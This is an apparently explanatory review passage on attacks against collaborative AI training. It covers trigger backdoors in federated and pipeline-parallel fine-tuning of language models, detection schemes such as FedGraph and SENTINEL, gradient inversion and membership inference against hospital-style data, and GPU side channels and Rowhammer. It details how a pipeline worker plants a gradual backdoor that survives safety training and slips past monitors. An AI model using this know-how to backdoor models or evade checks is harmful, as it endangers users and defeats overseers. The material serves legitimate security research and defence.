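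In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors in this setting over 20 rounds with ten participants, up to four of them hostile. They used three language models with about seven billion parameters each. The attackers mixed poisoned examples into their training data and enlarged their updates by a fifth. One aim was to make the model respond negatively whenever a trigger appeared. The table shows how often this worked, averaged over five kinds of trigger. FreqFed, like FLAME, groups similar updates to detect suspicious ones.

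| Model | Plain averaging | FLAME | FreqFed | FedGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 68% | 74% | 72% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 32% | 33% | 0.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 24% | 17% | 24% | 1.5% |

Without the trigger, the rate under plain averaging was 5% or less for every model. FLAME made the problem worse for LLaMA2 because it rejected only 16% of the hostile updates but half of the honest ones. The attackers all had the same goal, so their updates resembled one another, while honest updates varied with each participant's data. A filter that looks for outliers therefore tends to reject honest participants.

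FedGraph, the defence that Chen and colleagues propose, treats close agreement between participants as a possible sign of attack. It links any two participants whose updates point in nearly the same direction, then measures how many links each participant has, how close it is to the others in the resulting network, and how often it lies on the shortest path between two of them. It gives no weight to participants whose measurements don't fit the majority's. In the LLaMA2 tests, it caught 95.5% of hostile updates and rejected 2.3% of honest ones. Detection fell to 85% when participants' data differed very strongly, and to 56% for one of the five triggers.

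This defence probably wouldn't expose a lone attacker, because it relies on several attackers sending similar updates. Attackers who knew about it could also try to make their updates less similar.

The experiment shows that triggers can survive federated fine-tuning, but not that the models would otherwise have seemed normal. When the attackers tried to make the model answer dangerous requests, LLaMA2 under plain averaging complied in 43% to 57% of cases with the trigger and 40% to 47% without it, so an ordinary safety test would have revealed the problem. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was also above 250,000 under plain averaging. Guessing at random from LLaMA2's vocabulary would score about 32,000, so users would notice how poor the model was.

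### Attacks from the middle of a pipeline

A large language model may not fit on any one participant's machine. Pipeline-parallel training splits the model into stages, each a block of consecutive layers, and gives each machine, or worker, one stage. The first worker turns text into activations, the intermediate numbers passed between layers, and sends them to the next worker. The last worker compares the model's prediction with the correct text. Gradients then travel back through the stages, and each worker uses them to adjust its own layers.

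Robust aggregation rules don't protect the exchanges between pipeline stages. Krum and the median compare several participants' versions of the same update, but pipeline stages do different jobs, so their outputs aren't comparable. A corrupted activation also passes through every later stage, and by the time the error is obvious, an honest worker may appear to be the cause.

A worker that holds a middle stage of the model sees neither the training text nor the model's answers, so it can't poison the data. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) showed that it can still plant a backdoor. They split a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model into four stages and gave the attacker the second, while the other workers were fine-tuning the model on conversations about finance.

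Before the group's training begins, the attacker downloads the public model that the group will start from. It trains its own stage, keeping the others fixed, until the whole model answers harmful requests when a trigger word is present and refuses them otherwise. It then subtracts the original stage from the altered one to get the change that creates the backdoor. During the group's training, the attacker adds this change to its stage in ten small steps.

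The error on held-back finance examples, which the group normally used to measure progress, hardly changed. But when the prompt contained the trigger word, the share of harmful requests that received a safe response, as judged by a second language model, fell from 80% to 6%. Even without an attack, fine-tuning on finance data had left the model giving unsafe responses to about 20% of harmful requests.

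Ersoy and colleagues then trained the finished model to refuse harmful requests, as a careful developer might, but the backdoor still worked for more than 60% of them. The same safety training erased the backdoor when the attacker had added the whole change at the start, so the gradual method was harder to remove as well as harder to notice.

The attack depends on knowing the original model and which layers the attacker will hold. Open projects generally start from public models, so the original model is easy to identify, and an attacker who doesn't know which layers to expect could prepare a separate change for each possible stage. The main results come from one small model and one set of training data, so they don't show how well the attack would work on much larger models. Ersoy and colleagues also didn't test the attack against any method for detecting dishonest workers.

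### Checking the work of untrusted trainers

Mohaghegh Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, describe a detection method for pipelines in which several workers hold copies of each stage and process different batches. Trusted computers between the stages keep a running average of the activations that pass through:

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\bar h_t$$

Here *h̄<sub>t</sub>* is the average activation from that stage's workers at step *t*, and β sets how slowly the running average changes. With β = 0.9, a running average of 2.0 and a new value of 3.0 give 2.1. SENTINEL keeps a similar average for the gradients passed backward. It measures each worker's distance from these averages in four ways and flags unusual values. A worker that repeatedly exceeds the limits is removed. Earlier violations are cleared if a worker stays within them for long enough.

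In the main tests, 128 workers trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and a quarter of the workers at each stage were hostile. SENTINEL detected over 90% of the workers that tampered with activations, whatever method they used. Without SENTINEL, some of these attacks ruined training. When attackers sent only zeros, the model's final loss was 11.8, compared with 3.8 when SENTINEL was used or when there was no attack.

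SENTINEL missed every worker that reversed its gradients or randomly flipped some of their signs, but these attacks did less damage, with a final loss between 3.9 and 4.0. This is consistent with a theorem in the same paper, under which workers who stay within SENTINEL's limits can push training only a limited distance from a good solution. Results were less consistent with larger models. In one test with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, nearly two thirds of the workers SENTINEL flagged for sending old activations were honest, and it caught none of those adding noise to activations. With a four-billion-parameter model, it caught 69% of the attackers in a mixed test.

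The method also requires the computers between stages to be trustworthy, as well as the workers at the first and last stages. More than half the workers at every other stage must be honest, and everyone must be honest for an initial period of training. An organisation running an open project could meet most of these conditions by operating the key machines itself, but participants would then have to trust that organisation.

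Mohaghegh Dolatabadi and colleagues list backdoors among the threats that SENTINEL does not address. The attack by Ersoy and colleagues would be a difficult case for SENTINEL because it has little effect on ordinary text and changes the model gradually, and SENTINEL's averages adapt to gradual change. If the attacker were the only worker holding its stage, those averages would also come entirely from the attacker's output.

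Another approach is to have a second worker repeat each calculation and compare the results. According to SENTINEL's comparison, this method, which Lu and colleagues proposed in 2024, catches every attack but halves training speed, because half the workers are checking the other half. Checking only a random sample would take less computation, but some attacks can wreck training within a few steps, before a check reaches them. To catch a backdoor like the one in the pipeline experiment, the checker would also have to repeat the changes to the worker's parameters. If it only copied the altered stage and recalculated the activations, its results would match the attacker's.

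Some open projects use financial incentives instead. *Scaling Decentralized Learning with FLock* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which both trainers and the validators who score their work put down a deposit. A trainer's final score is the average of the validators' scores, weighted by the validators' deposits. If validators with deposits of 60, 20 and 20 give scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, the result is 0.7. Validators earn more when their scores are close to this result, which discourages careless scoring but also rewards agreement with whoever has the largest deposit.

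Cheng and colleagues, some of whom work for the company behind FLock, fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter model for eight simulated government agencies. They report that attacks succeeded at least 68% less often than against a baseline model. But a validator can only penalise faults that its tests detect, and a well-made backdoor leaves ordinary test scores unchanged.

### Looking for a trigger nobody has disclosed

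The researchers could measure every success rate in these experiments because they had chosen the trigger, so they could add it to test inputs and count how often the backdoor worked. When FedGraph reduces a success rate to zero, it has stopped the backdoors that Chen and colleagues planted. A victim in a real federation can't use this test to show that a model is clean, because they don't know which trigger to try.

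Testing every combination of codes soon becomes impractical. If the hospitals' records contain 500 possible codes, there are about 21 million combinations of three codes and 255 billion combinations of five. Even if every combination could be tested, a sudden change in the prediction might be medically justified, so someone would have to judge each suspicious case. In a language model, the trigger could be any phrase or topic.

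A detector's success against five known triggers is weak evidence that it will catch a sixth, particularly if its designers chose its settings using the first five. Simulated attacks also cannot show how many models in use already contain backdoors, because successful backdoors go undetected.

Defences that don't need to recognise a trigger avoid part of this problem. A cap on updates limits every participant's influence, and repeating a calculation exposes a false result whatever the reason for it. But a hospital that runs the correct program on falsified records and stays under the cap would pass both checks.

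## Experiments in reconstructing private data from updates

Honest participants also face a risk, because a server that can read their updates may be able to reconstruct the records used to compute them. This is called gradient inversion, and in the simplest case it requires only a single division.

### An exact leak in the first layer

Networks for numerical records often begin with a fully connected layer. Each neuron in that layer multiplies every field of a record *x* by a weight, adds a constant called the bias and obtains *z* = *w*·*x* + *b*. Let *s* be the error signal, the rate at which the loss changes with *z*. The gradients for that neuron are then

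$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}=s\,x,\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b}=s$$

Dividing the first by the second gives *x*, the record itself.

Suppose a patient's record lists 3 earlier admissions and a stay of 5 days, and the error signal is 0.2. The weight gradients are then 0.6 and 1.0, and the bias gradient is 0.2. Dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient gives 3 and 5, the values in the record. The server doesn't need to know the error signal beforehand, because the bias gradient equals it.

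A second record in the batch makes the result wrong. If that record is for a patient with 1 earlier admission, a stay of 9 days and an error signal of 0.1, the gradients add up to (0.7, 1.9) and 0.3, and the quotient is about (2.3, 6.3), which matches neither patient. If the second error signal were −0.1, the quotient would be (5, 1), with both values outside the range between the two records.

Large batches don't always protect the records in them. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero unless *z* is positive, and a record that leaves a neuron at zero adds nothing to that neuron's gradients. If only one record in a batch of thousands activates a neuron, the division returns that record exactly. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes separating the mixtures as the central challenge for these attacks.

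### Guessing the data and checking the gradient

When division fails, an attacker can search for data that would have produced the gradient it received. This is gradient matching:

$$\hat x=\arg\min_{x}\; d\bigl(\nabla_w\,\ell(w;x,y),\,g\bigr)+\lambda R(x)$$

Here *g* is the participant's gradient, *y* is the label, *d* measures the distance between two gradients, and *R*, weighted by λ, penalises implausible data. The attacker usually starts from random noise. They compute the gradient the noise would produce on the shared model, adjust the noise to bring that gradient closer to *g*, and repeat both steps thousands of times.

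Zhu and colleagues introduced the method in 2019 and recovered images from small, shallow networks. In 2020, Geiping and colleagues recovered larger images from deeper networks by comparing the directions of the gradients and using a penalty that favours smooth images. Later papers claimed success with large batches and with several passes of local training. According to *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025), many of these results relied on simplified networks or idealised training conditions.

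Different data can produce the same gradient, so matching the gradient doesn't guarantee finding the right data. In *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning*, He and Anle (2025) encountered this problem in systems that learn by trial and error, where false solutions described events that could not happen. They used penalties to exclude such solutions, but their attacker already needed to have 0.3% of the training data.

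### How the families of attack compare

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, divide the attacks into three families. Optimisation attacks use gradient matching. Generative attacks use a network that produces realistic images, so the attacker searches only among plausible pictures. Analytic attacks calculate the data directly, usually after the server has altered the model. Guo and colleagues tested all three, mostly on ResNet-18, a standard image network, with 64 pictures from each of four datasets.

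Optimisation attacks need the fewest assumptions, but they did worse with larger batches, larger images, deeper networks and models that had already learned their task. A single image sent through the deeper ResNet-50 was harder to recover than a batch of 64 sent through ResNet-18.

Repeated labels also made recovery harder, because images of the same class produce similar gradients. Reconstructions of four images from different classes had a structural similarity to the originals of 0.74, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.41 for four images of the same class. The hospitals' model has only two labels, readmitted and not readmitted, so any batch of three or more records contains a repeat.

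Guo and colleagues also tested federated averaging. The table shows the similarity they achieved on small photographs with local batches of 16.

| What the server does | One local pass | Five local passes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulates local training with the correct settings | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Simulates it with the wrong settings | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Treats the update as a single gradient | 0.15 | 0.13 |

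They conclude that federated averaging resists these attacks by itself. But the company running the hospitals' project would know the correct settings, because it supplies the training program. When the attacker knew those settings, five passes protected the images no better than one.

The generative attacks produced convincing pictures that overstated how much the gradients revealed. When Guo and colleagues replaced the real gradient with random noise, one attack still produced pictures similar to the originals, provided it had the correct labels. The attack generated typical members of a class, and the participant's gradient contributed little. Another attack worked only on networks with sigmoid activations, which modern designs rarely use, and a third needed training data similar to the participant's own.

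Analytic attacks did best. In one, the server adds a layer that sorts images into narrow bands by a property such as brightness, so that most images are alone in their band. With 1,000 bands and batches of 64, the attack recovered at least 60 of the 64 images exactly in all three collections tested. Guo and colleagues still consider it impractical because participants can easily detect the extra layer.

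### Modern image networks mostly resist

In a study first posted in August 2025 and since revised, Valadi and colleagues conclude that an honest-but-curious server is unlikely to reconstruct images from modern, well-tuned vision networks, even if each update comes from a single image. Five of the seven authors work for Scaleout Systems, which develops federated learning software, so they have an interest in the answer. However, the team gave the attacker nearly every advantage, including known labels, a single training step and target images chosen for being vulnerable.

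Researchers also strengthened the attack by using statistics from batch normalisation layers. Many image networks contain these layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them using the current batch's mean and spread. The layers also keep running averages, typically nine tenths of the old value plus one tenth of the new batch's value, and participants may send these to the server. The server knows the old averages because it sent them out, so it can calculate the batch's own values. If a running mean rises from 2.0 to 2.1, the batch's mean was 10 × 2.1 − 9 × 2.0 = 3.0. The attacker can then favour images that would produce that mean.

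In a test with batches of 16 small images, this raised the similarity score from 0.030 to 0.054 on one version of ResNet-18. Both scores are very low, but the reconstructions kept recognisable content, so Valadi and colleagues also judged success by eye. A second version resisted the attack. It differed only in whether normalisation came before or after the main calculation in each block.

When five modern classifiers in their usual configurations were attacked on full-sized photographs, only Swin-T leaked recognisable structure. When the batch contained two images instead of one, the reconstructions from Swin-T were almost pure noise.

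A failed attack has two possible explanations. The gradient may not contain enough information, or the search may have gone astray. Valadi and colleagues designed a cheaper test to help tell these apart. It follows a straight path from random noise *x*<sub>0</sub> to the true image *x*\*:

$$x(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,x_0+\alpha\,x^{*},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

At points along the path, the test takes a small step towards the true image and measures how much closer the gradients become. It then tries ten random steps of the same length. If a random step often brings the gradients closer than the step towards the true image does, matching gradients will not guide an attacker who starts from noise to that image. The table shows how often this happened with three networks that locate objects in photographs.

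| Network | Training mode | Inference mode | What the full attack recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-nano | 97% | 0% | Faint but visible shapes, in inference mode only |
| RetinaNet | 88% | 68% | Nothing recognisable |
| DETR | 91% | 91% | Nothing recognisable |

In inference mode, normalisation uses fixed averages instead of the current batch's, which makes the gradient easier to invert. Developers don't normally train YOLOv8-nano this way, so its leak matters mainly as a warning against careless configuration. The leak was also easy to miss, because the distance between gradients varied by only about 10⁻¹⁰ along the whole path and the attack failed at ordinary numerical precision.

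The test can rule out an easy attack but can't predict that an attack will succeed. On small images, two networks had a clear signal towards the target almost everywhere, yet the full attack on them failed. On full-sized photographs, the test gave 0% for every network, including those that resisted the attack, because random steps were too weak a comparison. The finding about full-sized photographs is therefore based on failed attacks.

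Valadi and colleagues say their conclusion does not cover malicious servers, data other than images, or attackers who have learned what the participant's images typically look like. They cite an earlier attack that used such knowledge to reconstruct full-sized photographs from a type of network that resisted reconstruction in their own tests. Each setting had only one target image. They also warn that common medical-imaging models, which are often small and work on low-resolution pictures, resemble the designs that leaked data.

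### Exact recovery without tampering

Some attacks recover data exactly from an honest participant's update on an unaltered model. *SPEAR++* (2025) describes one for fully connected ReLU layers. For a whole batch, the weight gradient is a product of two matrices,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W}=S\,X^{\top}$$

where the columns of *X* are the records and *S* holds the error signal for every neuron and record. Many pairs of matrices have the same product. But ReLU neurons are inactive for about half the records, which makes about half the entries of *S* zero, and a wrong pair is very unlikely to contain so many zeros. The attack searches for the pair that does.

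The researchers tested it on small photographs and counted a batch as recovered if the copies were practically perfect.

| Neurons in the layer | Images in the batch | Batches recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 65 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 41% |
| 4,000 | 150 | 100% |
| 4,000 | 210 | 7% |

The method requires a batch no larger than the number of inputs. That condition is easy to meet for these photographs, which consist of 3,072 numbers each, but a hospital record with 50 fields would limit the batch to 50 patients. If the fully connected layer comes later in the network, the attack recovers only the intermediate values that enter it.

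Text is more vulnerable to reconstruction than photographs. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. *DAGER* (2024) uses the fact that certain gradients in the first layer are combinations of the embeddings in the batch. Suppose a text consisted of two tokens with the embeddings (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). In every combination of these, the third number equals twice the first plus the second. The embedding (2, 1, 4) breaks this rule, so its token can't have been in the text.

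The attacker applies this test to every token in the model's vocabulary, then rebuilds the sentences one token at a time, using the next layer's gradients to check each possible continuation. Because the vocabulary is finite, the attacker can find the exact text instead of approaching it by small adjustments.

The attack works as long as the batch has fewer tokens than the model's embeddings have dimensions, which is 768 for GPT-2 and 4,096 for LLaMA-2 7B. With batches of 64 film reviews, the attack recovered about 98% of the words from LLaMA-2 but under 3% from GPT-2. The larger language model therefore leaked more, whereas deeper image networks leaked less in the tests by Guo and colleagues. If a discharge summary ran to 500 tokens, the attack could work on LLaMA-2 with batches of up to about eight summaries.

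Repeated local training gave little protection here. After ten passes over 16 reviews in small batches, the attack still recovered about 95% of the words from GPT-2. It did worse on BERT, a model that reads each sentence in both directions, because the attacker can't check a sentence's beginning before knowing its end. With batches of eight reviews, the attack recovered 37% of the words from BERT.

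Joint fine-tuning often uses LoRA, which adds small matrices of parameters whose narrower dimension is called the rank. *DAGER* reports recovering about 95% of the words at rank 256. *MineGrad* (2026) gives a typical range of 1 to 64 and notes that *DAGER*'s attack needs the rank to be at least the number of tokens in the batch, which at rank 64 allows only a few sentences.

Later attacks have loosened some of these limits. *SOMP* (2026) reports better recovery from large batches and long texts. *DAGER* uses a pass-or-fail test for each token, so a little noise in the gradients can make it reject the right one. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) instead adjust the embeddings gradually towards a valid combination. With a four-billion-parameter model and noise of up to 0.001 per gradient value, they report recovering more than 70% of the words, where *DAGER* recovered almost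 none.

This result undermines defences that were judged safe because they stopped the attacks known at the time, though it doesn't break the guarantee of differential privacy. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, propose adding noise only at right angles to the gradient, so that the update still points partly in the right direction. They report success against five established inversion attacks, but a future attack might be less affected by the noise.

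### When the server alters the model

A malicious server can choose parameters that separate the records. With the same two patients, (3, 5) and (1, 9), the server could make one neuron active for anyone with an earlier admission and another active only for people with more than two earlier admissions. It would set the later layers so that both neurons affect the prediction equally.

| Neuron | Weight gradients | Bias gradient |
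|---|---|---|
| Active above zero admissions | (0.7, 1.9) | 0.3 |
| Active above two admissions | (0.6, 1.0) | 0.2 |
| Difference | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 |

The difference contains only the patient between the two thresholds, and division gives (1, 9). The second neuron alone gives (3, 5).

Diana and colleagues turned this idea into an attack on tables of numerical records. The server gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights but a different threshold, which divides the batch into slices. In the next round, the server discards the empty slices and divides the others more finely.

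The attacker also has to know when a slice contains just one record. A wrongly reconstructed photograph usually looks wrong, but a blend of two patients' records can look like a real patient. The server therefore changes the model's final layer at random between rounds, which changes the proportions of any blend but not the direction of a slice with a single record. The server can confirm that it has separated the records by checking whether it can rebuild the old slice from the new, finer ones.

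In tests on income records from a US survey, the attack recovered all 2,048 records held by one participant in 11 rounds, with no false ones. An earlier attack had found nearly 1,000 after four rounds, but it also produced about 430 false records that the attacker couldn't tell from the real ones. The main tests used a small fully connected network, and the participant computed one gradient over all its data in each round. A hospital that trained this way would be exposed, because every update it sent to the server would be computed from the same patients' records.

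Language models are open to tampering as well. *MineGrad* describes a server that designs the pretrained model so that fine-tuning leaks the participant's data. By combining gradients from several of the added matrices, the attack can recover more tokens than the rank of any single matrix. Secure aggregation doesn't always help, either. Guo and colleagues describe an attack, LOKI, in which the server gives each participant different image filters so that it can separate their contributions within the sum.

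Guo and colleagues, like Valadi and colleagues, treat tampering as the lesser threat because participants can detect it. But Diana and colleagues assume that participants load whatever model they receive. Every neuron in their altered layer has the same weights, so participants would easily notice it, but only if they inspected the model. A check built into the company's own training program would offer little protection if the company were the attacker. Comparing fingerprints of the model wouldn't help either if the server sent every hospital the same altered copy. The hospitals would need their own software to examine the parameters before training.

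### Learning facts without recovering records

In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If the model was trained only on patients with a certain disease, confirming that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. In property inference, the attacker tries to learn a fact about a participant's data as a whole, such as the share of patients who live alone. Guo and colleagues list both as threats, but they call reconstruction the most powerful and tested only that.

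An attacker can answer such questions with some of the attacks already described. The server that used two doctored parameters to detect a chosen image in a participant's batch was performing membership inference. *DAGER*'s first stage reveals which tokens a text contains. That might be enough to show that a hospital's notes mention a certain drug, even if the attacker never reconstructs the sentences.

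Fellow participants can attempt membership inference using only the shared model, because models often fit their training records better than similar new ones. Suppose the model predicts a 97% chance of readmission for a patient who was readmitted. Its loss on that record is −ln 0.97, or about 0.03. If its loss on comparable patients outside the training data averages 0.40, the low loss suggests that this patient's record was used in training. The attacker must already have the record to run this test, and an easy case can have a low loss even if it was not used in training.

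The value of a positive result also depends on how many people the attacker tests. If 100,000 of a region's million residents are in the training data, a test that flags 5% of them and 1% of everyone else will flag 5,000 people correctly and 9,000 wrongly. A flagged person then has a 36% chance of being in the data, up from 10% before the test. A hospital testing one well-known patient might find that useful, but it couldn't compile a reliable list.

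In property inference, an attacker can train many models on data with and without a given property, then train a classifier to tell the resulting updates apart. CHAMP's attacker used the same approach to check whether its own poison had reached the shared model. Hospital A can calculate the other hospitals' combined contribution by subtraction and apply such a classifier to it. With four other hospitals, it would learn about the group but couldn't be sure which hospital's data had the property. In a federation of two, or in a round that only one other hospital joined, it would learn about that hospital alone.

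Valadi and colleagues say that gradients may reveal attributes of the data or statistical patterns even when nobody can recover an image, but they leave this for future work. Differential privacy for single records directly limits membership inference but does much less against property inference.

### Which data, models and servers

The evidence for reconstruction varies with the data, the model, and whether the server follows the protocol. In all the entries below, the server can read each participant's update separately and nobody has added protective noise.

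| Data and model | Server that follows the protocol | Server that alters the model |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, modern networks in normal configurations | Improbable, though tests used few images | Well supported if participants don't inspect the model |
| Images, small or older networks | Plausible, with strong results for some designs | Well supported if participants don't inspect the model |
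| Numerical records, fully connected networks | Exact if a record activates a neuron alone; harder with large batches and few fields | Well supported, with up to 2,048 records recovered |
| Text, all parameters trained | Well supported for GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 within their token limits | Not needed within those limits |
| Text, LoRA at typical ranks | Limited to very short texts for *DAGER*'s method | Supported by *MineGrad* |

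The hospitals' readmission model would use numerical records, so the reassuring results on photographs provide little evidence about its risks. Valadi and colleagues make the same point about a Swedish readmission project, which ended after the data protection authority raised the risk of gradient inversion. If the company follows the protocol and each update covers thousands of patients, the experiments show no reliable way for it to extract all their records. If the company alters the model and nobody checks, it could recover complete records and know they were genuine.

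## Laboratory attacks between customers sharing hardware

The way a cloud provider divides its hardware determines whether another customer can read or change the hospitals' training. Researchers test this by running a victim program and an attacker program on the same real machine and measuring what passes between them. A successful attack proves that isolation can fail on that chip with those settings, but a failed attack proves much less, as it does in simulations.

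### How customers share a GPU

The simplest way to share a GPU is time slicing, in which programs take turns using the whole GPU while all their data stay in its memory. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service runs several programs at once on different parts of the chip. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) partitions the chip into slices, each with its own processors and its own portion of cache and memory. A provider can also give each customer a whole GPU in a server that holds several.

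The separation between customers also depends on the software around the GPU. A container is a packaged program that shares the host's operating system kernel, and usually its GPU driver, with other containers. A virtual machine is a stronger barrier because it has its own operating system and driver, and partly because software flaws sometimes let programs escape from containers.

| Arrangement | What each tenant has to itself | What tenants still have in common |
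|---|---|---|
| Time slicing | The GPU's processors, for a moment at a time | GPU memory chips, caches, usually the driver |
| MIG slices in containers | Processors and a portion of cache and memory | The driver and some of the hardware that manages memory |
| MIG slices in virtual machines | The same, plus a driver | The host software that coordinates the drivers, and some hardware |
| A whole GPU each | A GPU and its memory | The host's main memory, sometimes the links between GPUs |

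### How one program can sense another

When two programs need the same component at the same time, each slows the other down. An attacker can therefore measure how long its own work takes to detect when a neighbour is busy, without reading the neighbour's data. This kind of leak is called a side channel. If the two programs are working together, they can use the slowdown as a covert channel, in which one creates a burst of traffic to signal a 1 and stays idle to signal a 0.

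Researchers measure covert channels in bits per second. To test a side channel, they usually record the delays that known programs cause, train a classifier on the recordings, and count how often it correctly identifies the program from new recordings.

### Between slices of one GPU

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) identifies two leaks between MIG slices on the GH200, although NVIDIA advertises the isolation between slices as complete and enforced by hardware. The GH200 joins a processor to a GPU so that the GPU can read the processor's memory directly. Hardware counters record how often the GPU reads each region of that memory, and by default the driver moves a region's data into the GPU's own memory after 256 reads.

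All the slices share a limited pool of counters. If one tenant uses many of them, another tenant's counts disappear and its data stay in place longer, which the second tenant can detect. The driver also leaks information, because it responds more slowly to one tenant while it is serving another.

The covert channel through the counters carried about 8,500 bits per second, with 1.5% of the bits wrong. The one through the driver carried about 8,100 bits per second, with 4% wrong, but the message got through in only about half of the runs.

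Nazaraliyev and colleagues used the driver's delays as a side channel and trained a classifier to identify which of 20 language models a neighbour was running. It was right about 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. The models were small, with at most about three billion parameters, and were answering prompts, not training. Accuracy fell to 72% when they trained the classifier on one provider's machine and tested it on another's. The two machines had different driver versions, so the lower figure is probably closer to what a real attacker could expect. In a test with one small model handling one request at a time, they also used the delays to estimate the combined length of prompt and answer, with an average error of about five tokens.

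NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but told the researchers that it did not consider them a security issue. It called the leakage coarse and said that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, its high-speed connection between GPUs. Nazaraliyev and colleagues answer that their attack doesn't need shared NVLink, because the contention arises in the driver and in memory management. They also outline a finer attack that could estimate to within 5% how often a victim reads a region of memory.

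NVIDIA is right that the demonstrated leakage is coarse, since none of these attacks recovered a parameter or a word of text. But its point about NVLink doesn't address the leaks the researchers found, and a customer who was promised complete isolation might reasonably expect that others sharing the hardware can't tell which model that customer runs.

The researchers suggest giving each slice its own counters and isolating the driver's work for each tenant. Virtual machines would provide separate drivers, but NVIDIA doesn't support virtual GPUs on the GH200's type of processor. Virtual machines may not fully prevent such attacks on other hardware either, because Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite another 2026 attack, MIGraine, that crossed MIG slices even when each slice was a separate virtual GPU.

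### Between separate GPUs

Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) studied NVLink itself in *NVBleed*. Two programs on different GPUs in the same machine could signal to each other at about 70,600 bits per second, with just under 5% of the bits wrong. An attacker monitoring traffic on the link could also tell which of 18 applications a neighbour was running, with an F1 score of nearly 98% (F1 penalises both missed and false identifications).

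Researchers also found leakage between separate virtual machines on Google Cloud, although the victim and attacker had their own GPUs and exchanged no data. The GPUs were still physically linked by NVLink, and performance counters meant for software developers included other customers' traffic. The attacker could identify which animated character a victim was rendering with an F1 score above 88%. This result seems to conflict with NVIDIA's later statement that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink.

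The attack between virtual machines requires the attacker to run an older driver, because NVIDIA had already released an update that can restrict access to the counters. According to Zhang and colleagues, the major cloud providers let customers choose their driver version, and the victim's own driver makes no difference. They tested P100 and V100 GPUs, and left the newer NVLink and switches of the A100 generation for future work.

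Even without NVLink, tenants with separate GPUs may share main memory. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) had an attacker's GPU repeatedly read its own data from that memory and timed the reads. The reads slowed down when the victim's GPU wrote to many different pages of memory, but writing the same amount of data to only a few pages had almost no effect.

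The likely cause is the IOMMU, hardware that restricts each device to the memory it has permission to use. The IOMMU looks up those permissions in tables in main memory, and the lookups compete with the attacker's reads. The signal disappeared when the researchers switched off the IOMMU and returned when they switched it back on.

This covert channel carried only 20 bits per second, but almost without error. The side channel ranked a language model's answers by length almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. For models that give short refusals, it also revealed whether the model had refused a request, with a balanced accuracy of up to 95.5%. These attacks failed on about a third of newly started victim programs because the attacker couldn't separate one request from the next.

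These attacks also require the victim to send data steadily to main memory, as happens when a model is too large for its GPU. A widely used serving system that sent data in bursts leaked nothing usable. Song and colleagues also reduced the attacker to guessing by placing the two tenants on different memory controllers. That seems better than turning off the IOMMU, which protects against more serious attacks.

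### Recognising a model and stealing one

*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) distinguishes side-channel attacks that target a model's architecture, its parameters or its inputs. The attacks above identify a known model or reveal something about a request, such as its length, but they don't recover the parameters that make a trained model valuable. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an attack that did extract parameters from NVIDIA GPUs, but it measured electromagnetic emissions, which normally requires getting close to the hardware.

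A covert channel can carry parameters only if the attacker already has a program running on the victim's side. If a malicious software library got into the company's training system, which has no internet connection, it could read the model and signal it to a neighbouring tenant. The table shows how long that would take at the measured speeds, assuming 16 bits per parameter and no errors to correct.

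| What the library sends | Between GPUs over NVLink | Between MIG slices | Through main memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 256-bit encryption key | 0.004 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 13 seconds |
| A model with 10,000 parameters | 2 seconds | 19 seconds | 2.2 hours |
| 17 million fine-tuned parameters | 64 minutes | 9 hours | 157 days |
| A model with 7 billion parameters | 18 days | 5 months | 177 years |

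Encryption keys and small models such as the hospitals' could therefore leak quickly, while large models are much better protected by their size.

A neighbour who only identifies the hospitals' model would learn little that the five participants don't already know, but that information could still be useful to an outsider. For example, the backdoor attack on pipeline training required knowing which public model the group had started from. A neighbour might also be able to tell when each round of training begins, although these experiments didn't test that.

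### Flipping bits in a neighbour's memory

Rowhammer attacks can change data as well as reveal it. Computer memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells form rows. Repeatedly reading one row disturbs the charge in the rows next to it. The memory refreshes every cell many times a second, but if enough reads happen between two refreshes, a neighbouring bit can flip from 0 to 1 or 1 to 0. The attacker needs read permission only for its own rows.

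Researchers have known about the problem in ordinary computer memory for over a decade. Manufacturers added circuits that detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early, but attackers found access patterns that evade those circuits.

One flipped bit can ruin a model because of how computers store numbers. In the common 16-bit format, five bits hold an exponent, and changing the highest of them from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 65,536. This would change the hospitals' parameter for living alone from 0.5 to 32,768.

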